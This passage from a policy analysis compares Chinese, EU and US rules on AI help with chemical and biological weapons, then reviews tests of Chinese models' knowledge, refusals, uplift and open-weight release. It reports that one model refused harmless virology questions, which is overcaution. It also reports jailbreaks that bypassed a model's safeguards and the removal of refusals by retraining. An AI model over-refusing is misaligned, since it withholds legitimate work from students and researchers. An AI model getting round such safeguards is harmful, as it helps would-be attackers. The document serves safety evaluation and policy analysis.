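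| OpenAI | Biological, chemical; nuclear and radiological under research | Meaningful help to novices | Capability tests before release | Misuse safeguards and weight security | No release at High without safeguards; halt development at Critical | No outside approval | None in the policy |
| Google | CBRN | Help that adds severe expected harm | Early warning tests before first release | Misuse safeguards and a safety case | No external release without internal approval | Outside experts "as needed" | None in the policy |
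| EU code, under the AI Act | CBRN | Model with systemic risk | Evaluation of CBRN risk | Enough to make the risk acceptable | No release if the risk is unacceptable | AI Office, usually with independent evaluators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | CBRN | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | Only if the company's framework has one | State receives summaries; company discloses use of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
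| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | CBRN | Similar to SB 53 | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | Only if the company's framework has one | State oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### A model that helps novices

Suppose a developer runs a trial a month before launching a chatbot. The developer gives 30 novices the chatbot and another 30 only a search engine, then asks them all to plan a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as growing a dangerous pathogen. Three people succeed with the search engine and 12 with the chatbot. Biologists review the results and conclude that the chatbot would materially help a beginner make a biological weapon.

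The Chinese instruments give the developer plenty of relevant advice, but the result does not clearly trigger any duty. The developer could follow TC260's advice by retraining the model on filtered data or limiting who may use it, but both steps are optional. The AIIA commitments would not require it to publish the trial or delay the launch.

The developer must complete the filing before opening the chatbot to the public in mainland China, but the published rules do not list the trial among the required documents. The model could pass the standard's tests. If officials discovered the problem through their own questioning, they could still keep the chatbot offline until the developer fixed it. But they might never ask, and the developer is not clearly obliged to tell them.

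If the developer only published the weights, it would most likely not have to file. After launching a chatbot, it would have to act only if it discovered a user trying to make a weapon.

OpenAI's policy would require its Safety Advisory Group to consider whether the model had reached the High level, and this result would be strong evidence that it had. The company would then have to secure the model against theft and build safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It could keep developing the model meanwhile, because only the Critical level requires a halt.

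OpenAI would choose which safeguards to use. It could train the model to refuse, monitor conversations or limit the full version to trusted biologists. Its leaders could overrule the advisory group if they thought the safeguards were good enough, and the policy itself sets no penalty for being wrong.

Under the EU code, a signatory must compare the test result with its risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model in the EU. The company must give the AI Office its evidence and reasoning, and will usually need independent evaluators to test the model too. It has some freedom in setting the tiers and choosing safeguards.

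The AI Act requires a company to assess and reduce the risk even if it has not signed the code. If a company released the model without adequate safeguards, the Commission could fine it and have the model withdrawn, whether or not the company had signed.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework when a model has this ability. A developer that has committed to withhold such a model until safeguards are ready would violate the law by releasing it sooner, but one that has committed only to review the result may launch after the review. In either case, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release and may not make materially false statements about the danger.

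The trial would not count as a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt, so the developer would not have to report it within 15 days.

### Power to stop a launch and knowledge of when to use it

The EU code is the strictest in this example because it requires the company to test for the danger and not to release the model if the risk is too high. OpenAI's policy also requires testing and delaying release, but OpenAI can change it. California relies on public disclosure and the company's own commitments. Chinese regulators have the most direct power over a public chatbot, but they may not find out that they have a reason to use that power.

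China's filing requirement deserves more credit than Western comparisons often give it. A Chinese start-up must file even if it has little revenue or used little compute to train its model, whereas SB 53 does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever their capabilities in virology. Chinese companies also cannot change the filing rules when a competitor gets ahead, and they must satisfy officials before launch rather than explain themselves afterwards.

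Companies with Western frontier policies try to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, which is a better question to ask. They also publish enough detail for outsiders to notice when their commitments become weaker. Anthropic's change of February 2026 was easy to criticise because the old commitment was clear and the company kept a public record of its revisions. It would be much harder to show that a Chinese signatory had weakened its "safety risk baselines", since the AIIA commitments do not require it to publish them.

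China controls pathogens, chemicals and laboratories, and a would-be attacker still has to get past those controls. A Chinese official could therefore object that this comparison judges China by a Western idea of how to prevent an attack. The controls do matter to the overall danger, but Europe and the United States have such controls too. They also do not explain why a regulator that already tests chatbots with questions before launch should leave out questions about weapons.

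The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it may cover some Chinese developers. Its exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe must assess its systemic risks, including those from biological and chemical weapons, even if Chinese officials never ask for the results.

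## What tests of Chinese models show, and what open release changes

Leading Chinese models contain a great deal of knowledge about biology and chemistry relevant to weapons, and most of them refuse far fewer dangerous questions than the most cautious American models. Researchers know much less about how much the models would help a real person make a weapon. Most published results come from outside China, partly because Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone can test them without permission. But after releasing the weights, a developer can no longer apply most of the safeguards TC260 recommends.

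### Knowledge

The broadest recent comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, an American company. The report compares Reflection's own model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models, eight of them from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The table gives the highest score by a Chinese model on each of five tests.

| Subject | Questions | Highest Chinese score | For comparison |
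|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 33% beats the median expert |
| Advanced biology problems | 96 | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 14% beats the average biologist with a PhD |
| Virology laboratory work | 107 | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | Experts scored 21.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 100 | GLM-5.2, 60.7% | 31% beats the median expert |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons | 408 | GLM-5.3, 78.2% | Guessing gives 25% |

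Chinese models came first on every test except the one on human pathogens, where Beam led by 0.3 percentage points. Three of the biology tests are hard to pass by guessing, because a model must choose every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. A random guess on a list of four statements would succeed about 6% of the time.

These tests measure background knowledge, since the virology and chemistry questions leave out the most hazardous material. A high score means a model could explain why an experiment failed, but not that it would give a user instructions for a weapon, or that the user could follow them.

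Reflection also gave the models two longer tasks involving DNA sequences and software tools. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the first, a design task, on every attempt. The second tested whether a model could get a sequence past the checks that catch dangerous DNA orders. Kimi K3 had the highest average score on it, 46%. Each task used only ten sequences, and nobody ordered any DNA.

The scores show no sign that Chinese developers have broadly followed TC260's advice to keep weapons-related data out of training. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained without such data did far worse on similar questions. But the scores do not prove that companies ignored the advice, because a developer could have removed a small set of weapon designs without lowering its scores.

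### Refusal

Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses almost every direct request for help with an attack, but its safeguards are weak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and with up to 99.4% when the testers bypassed its safeguards.

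Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, had found a similar weakness in two earlier Moonshot models in July. Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* that Moonshot had begun an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Moonshot said it welcomed outside testing. It has not signed the AIIA commitments, which include a promise to red-team models before release.

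The most detailed figures on refusal come from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by specialists with doctorates, asking each model every question ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when the user is a member of the public, and answer the other 144, which are harmless.

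| Model | Country | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | Closed | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (May test) | United States | Closed | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (July test) | United States | Closed | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | United States | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | Under 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | Under 30% |
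| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% |

GLM-5.2 had the best score of any Chinese model. Some non-Chinese models also scored low. Models from the French company Mistral refused about 10% of the dangerous questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did about as badly. The difference between open and closed models is clearer than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese ones, since no open-weight model refused even half of the questions.

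Models with high refusal rates can also refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most of the other models answered more than 98%. Many of those it wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects, in areas such as virology and biosafety, so these refusals would inconvenience students and researchers in those fields.

Reflection repeated the test on newer models in November, and none of the eight Chinese ones refused more than 35.9% of the dangerous questions. Small differences between the two studies mean little, because GPT-oss 120B scored 61.3% in Reflection's study and 47.1% in SecureBio's. The two teams used different AI models to judge the answers. Reflection's judges included Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, two of the models it was testing.

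Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly everything, while Kimi K3, released three months earlier, refused very little. Moonshot may have improved its training, but the questions in the two tests also differ. FAR.AI asked directly for help with attacks, whereas many BioTIER questions look like ordinary research. A model could do well on FAR.AI's test and badly on BioTIER. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that companies use for filing, encourages this pattern because it requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest.

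The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, reported results similar to SecureBio's in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so it was at least moderately resistant to them.

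CAISI does not say how many biology questions it asked, and it did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested the American models with their developers' external filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. This is the right comparison for someone worried about an attacker, who can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. It is less fair for judging how well the companies trained their models to refuse, and Z.ai's own chatbot may behave more cautiously than the model CAISI ran.

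CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3 in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on safeguards when it released GLM-5.2.

### Measured uplift

Reflection also ran a small trial comparing Kimi K3 with an early version of Beam. It recruited 20 participants with no science background and at most an undergraduate education. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given and without knowing which one it was. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria.

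The ten people who used Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, and the ten who used Beam scored 0.4. But eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. Every participant used AI, so Reflection could compare the two models with each other but not with a search engine. The groups were also very small. If one person in a group of ten gets a high score, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to about 45%. Reflection also had an interest in finding no uplift, because it was about to release a model.

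Kimi K3 beat the expert reference score on all four biology tests, yet most of the novices who used it for an afternoon produced nothing of value. They may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

Marshall and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted real laboratory work, using AI models from mid-2025. AI did not significantly improve their overall results, although it seemed to help with individual steps. So many people failed in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that more laboratory trials are probably needed, because the usual tests leave out the physical obstacles to making a weapon.

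### Tests from 2025 and tests by Chinese institutes

In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in his company's safety tests. He said it had produced rare information about biological weapons without any blocks, but that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and did not publish the test questions or scores.

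SecureBio's results support Amodei's account of how rarely DeepSeek's models refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses more of BioTIER's dangerous questions than V3.1, but still fewer than a third. Amodei's view that the models were not yet dangerous is harder to apply now because Chinese models have since become much more capable.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models later in 2025, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. By July 2026, CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of a leading American model from December 2025.

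Chinese institutes have tested for weapons risks too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, found that none of the frontier models it tested had crossed the lab's red lines. Concordia AI did the biological and chemical part. It then set up a regular monitoring service, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The service covers 15 developers from several countries, and biological and chemical risks are two of its four subjects. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stopped improving.

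CAICT, the state institute behind the AIIA commitments, has published less on weapons. In its July 2025 test of 15 coding models, it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI. CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it. It therefore knows how to test models under attack, and could use similar methods for questions about toxins and pathogens and publish the results with the models named.

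### Company ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and Mistral. It describes inadequate safety as a global rather than regional problem. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai avoided a failing grade overall.

These grades concern companies more than models. Seven outside reviewers scored each company on 37 indicators, mainly using public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, and three of them failed.

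The ratings match the refusal tests for DeepSeek and Mistral, but not for xAI. Its Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of BioTIER's dangerous questions in May, more than any OpenAI model, but 68% in July. A buyer judging whether a model will help a poisoner should look at tests of that model, though the company's policies are more useful for judging whether its next model will be safe.

### What changes after a download

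When a company runs a model as a service, every request passes through its computers, so the company can require an account, check the question, block the answer, keep a record and suspend the user. According to Vallance, Anthropic recently used such controls to disrupt attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons.

Anyone who copies the files containing a model's weights can run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see their questions or cut off their access. They can also retrain the model to stop it refusing. CAISI tested only what a person could get from GLM-5.2 by typing requests, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

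Most of the countermeasures in TC260's framework assume that somebody responsible is running the service:

| Safeguard | What happens to it on a private copy |
|---|---|
| Leaving weapons data out of training | It survives, but a user can retrain the model or give it documents |
| Training the model to refuse | It survives until a user removes it |
| Filtering requests and answers | The user can leave the filter out |
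| Limiting features and checking who users are | The developer cannot enforce it |
| Keeping logs and tracing end use | The developer receives no records |
| Switching a model off or restoring an earlier version | The developer cannot reach the copy |

Reducing a dangerous ability before release is therefore more useful for an open model than adding a filter. In October, Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company could try the same with biology, although the filtering experiments suggest this works best if the developer starts before training.

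SecureBio's study shows how much difference a company's continued control over its service can make. The team tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice within a few weeks, and its refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The service had begun to block dangerous questions, so the change reached users without their installing anything. That control can just as easily make a service less safe, and GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points over the same period.

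#### Why nobody can recall the weights

A developer that finds a serious flaw in an open model can replace its own upload with a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies other people have made, so anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old version. People also build new models from the original. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on one sharing platform. *Beyond the binary* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it.

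A model's size limits who can run a private copy, at least for now. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of a high-end Nvidia H200 chip. Few individuals own that much hardware, so many users will rent it or use a hosting company. Those companies could check their customers and keep logs, which would restore some of the safeguards the developer has lost. But all of them would have to do so, because a malicious user could go to any company that does not. Smaller models fit on cheaper machines and are becoming more capable.

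### What the framework says about open models

TC260's 2025 edition was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warns that a flaw in a widely used base model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The second risk is more relevant to weapons, since a terrorist group would not need to train a model from nothing.

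TC260 responded by calling for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, a measure Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. It could help a company that has unknowingly built a product on a faulty model, but it does nothing about a criminal who removes a safeguard on purpose.

The 2026 edition covers open and closed models together in an entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 writes that poor safety training can mean either kind of model fails to learn the rules properly. It criticises closed models as opaque and hard to audit, and says the company designs the safety mechanism alone. With an open model, users can remove the mechanism, and the developer cannot update and repair every copy (无法实现全局更新修复).

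Critics are right that closed models are hard to check from outside. When a chatbot refuses a question, an outsider often can't tell whether the company trained it to refuse or recently added a filter. Open weights make independent checks much easier, and CAISI used them to test GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

But for weapons misuse, the faults of open models are more serious than those of closed ones, because a developer that has published a dangerous model has no remedy comparable to those of a closed developer, which can later let auditors in, explain its rules or offer vetted scientists a less restricted version. In this entry, TC260 lists both kinds of fault without saying which is more serious. It also does not suggest any ability so dangerous that a developer should keep the model's weights private.

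### The argument over open release

Chinese officials defend open models mainly on grounds of access, a theme of Fu Cong's September speech at the UN. TC260's 2026 supply-chain risks also include the possibility that certain countries could use export controls to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. Open weights offer some protection against this, because no foreign company or government can switch off a model that, for example, a hospital in Kenya already has on its own servers.

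Developers also have commercial reasons to release models openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese media in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary lead, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talented staff. Luong describes a loop in which free or cheap models win users, whose work improves the models and brings in more users. The approach also has supporters in the United States, including Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes him as saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used".

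The usual reply is that people can have access to AI without having access to every ability. A clinic that uses a model for diagnosis and paperwork would lose little if the developer removed detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations proposes releasing models in tiers, with weights published only when there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. This would not affect most current uses. But somebody has to decide what counts as credible evidence, and the uplift trials so far are too small to settle that.

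Defenders of open release can also argue that holding back one model achieves little if malicious users can already get others that answer dangerous questions just as well. BioTIER offers some support for this. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions at least some of the time, and adding five other models' answers raised the total only to 388.

Reflection rated Beam's biological and chemical risks as limited partly because comparable open models, most of them Chinese, were already available. That reasoning may well be right for Beam, which also refuses more dangerous questions than any of the Chinese models in the comparison. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, a problem that a fixed baseline such as OpenAI's avoids.

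The argument also applies only to abilities that are already public. The first developer to publish a model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon could not say that an equivalent was already available. Chinese companies now have the highest-scoring open models on several of the knowledge tests, so one of them could easily be first.

Beijing may eventually restrict some releases for its own reasons. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. The draft export controls of October could let officials examine a model before its weights go abroad. Companies could fit such a check into their plans, as the release of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, which left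 eleven days, enough to run BioTIER but not a laboratory trial.
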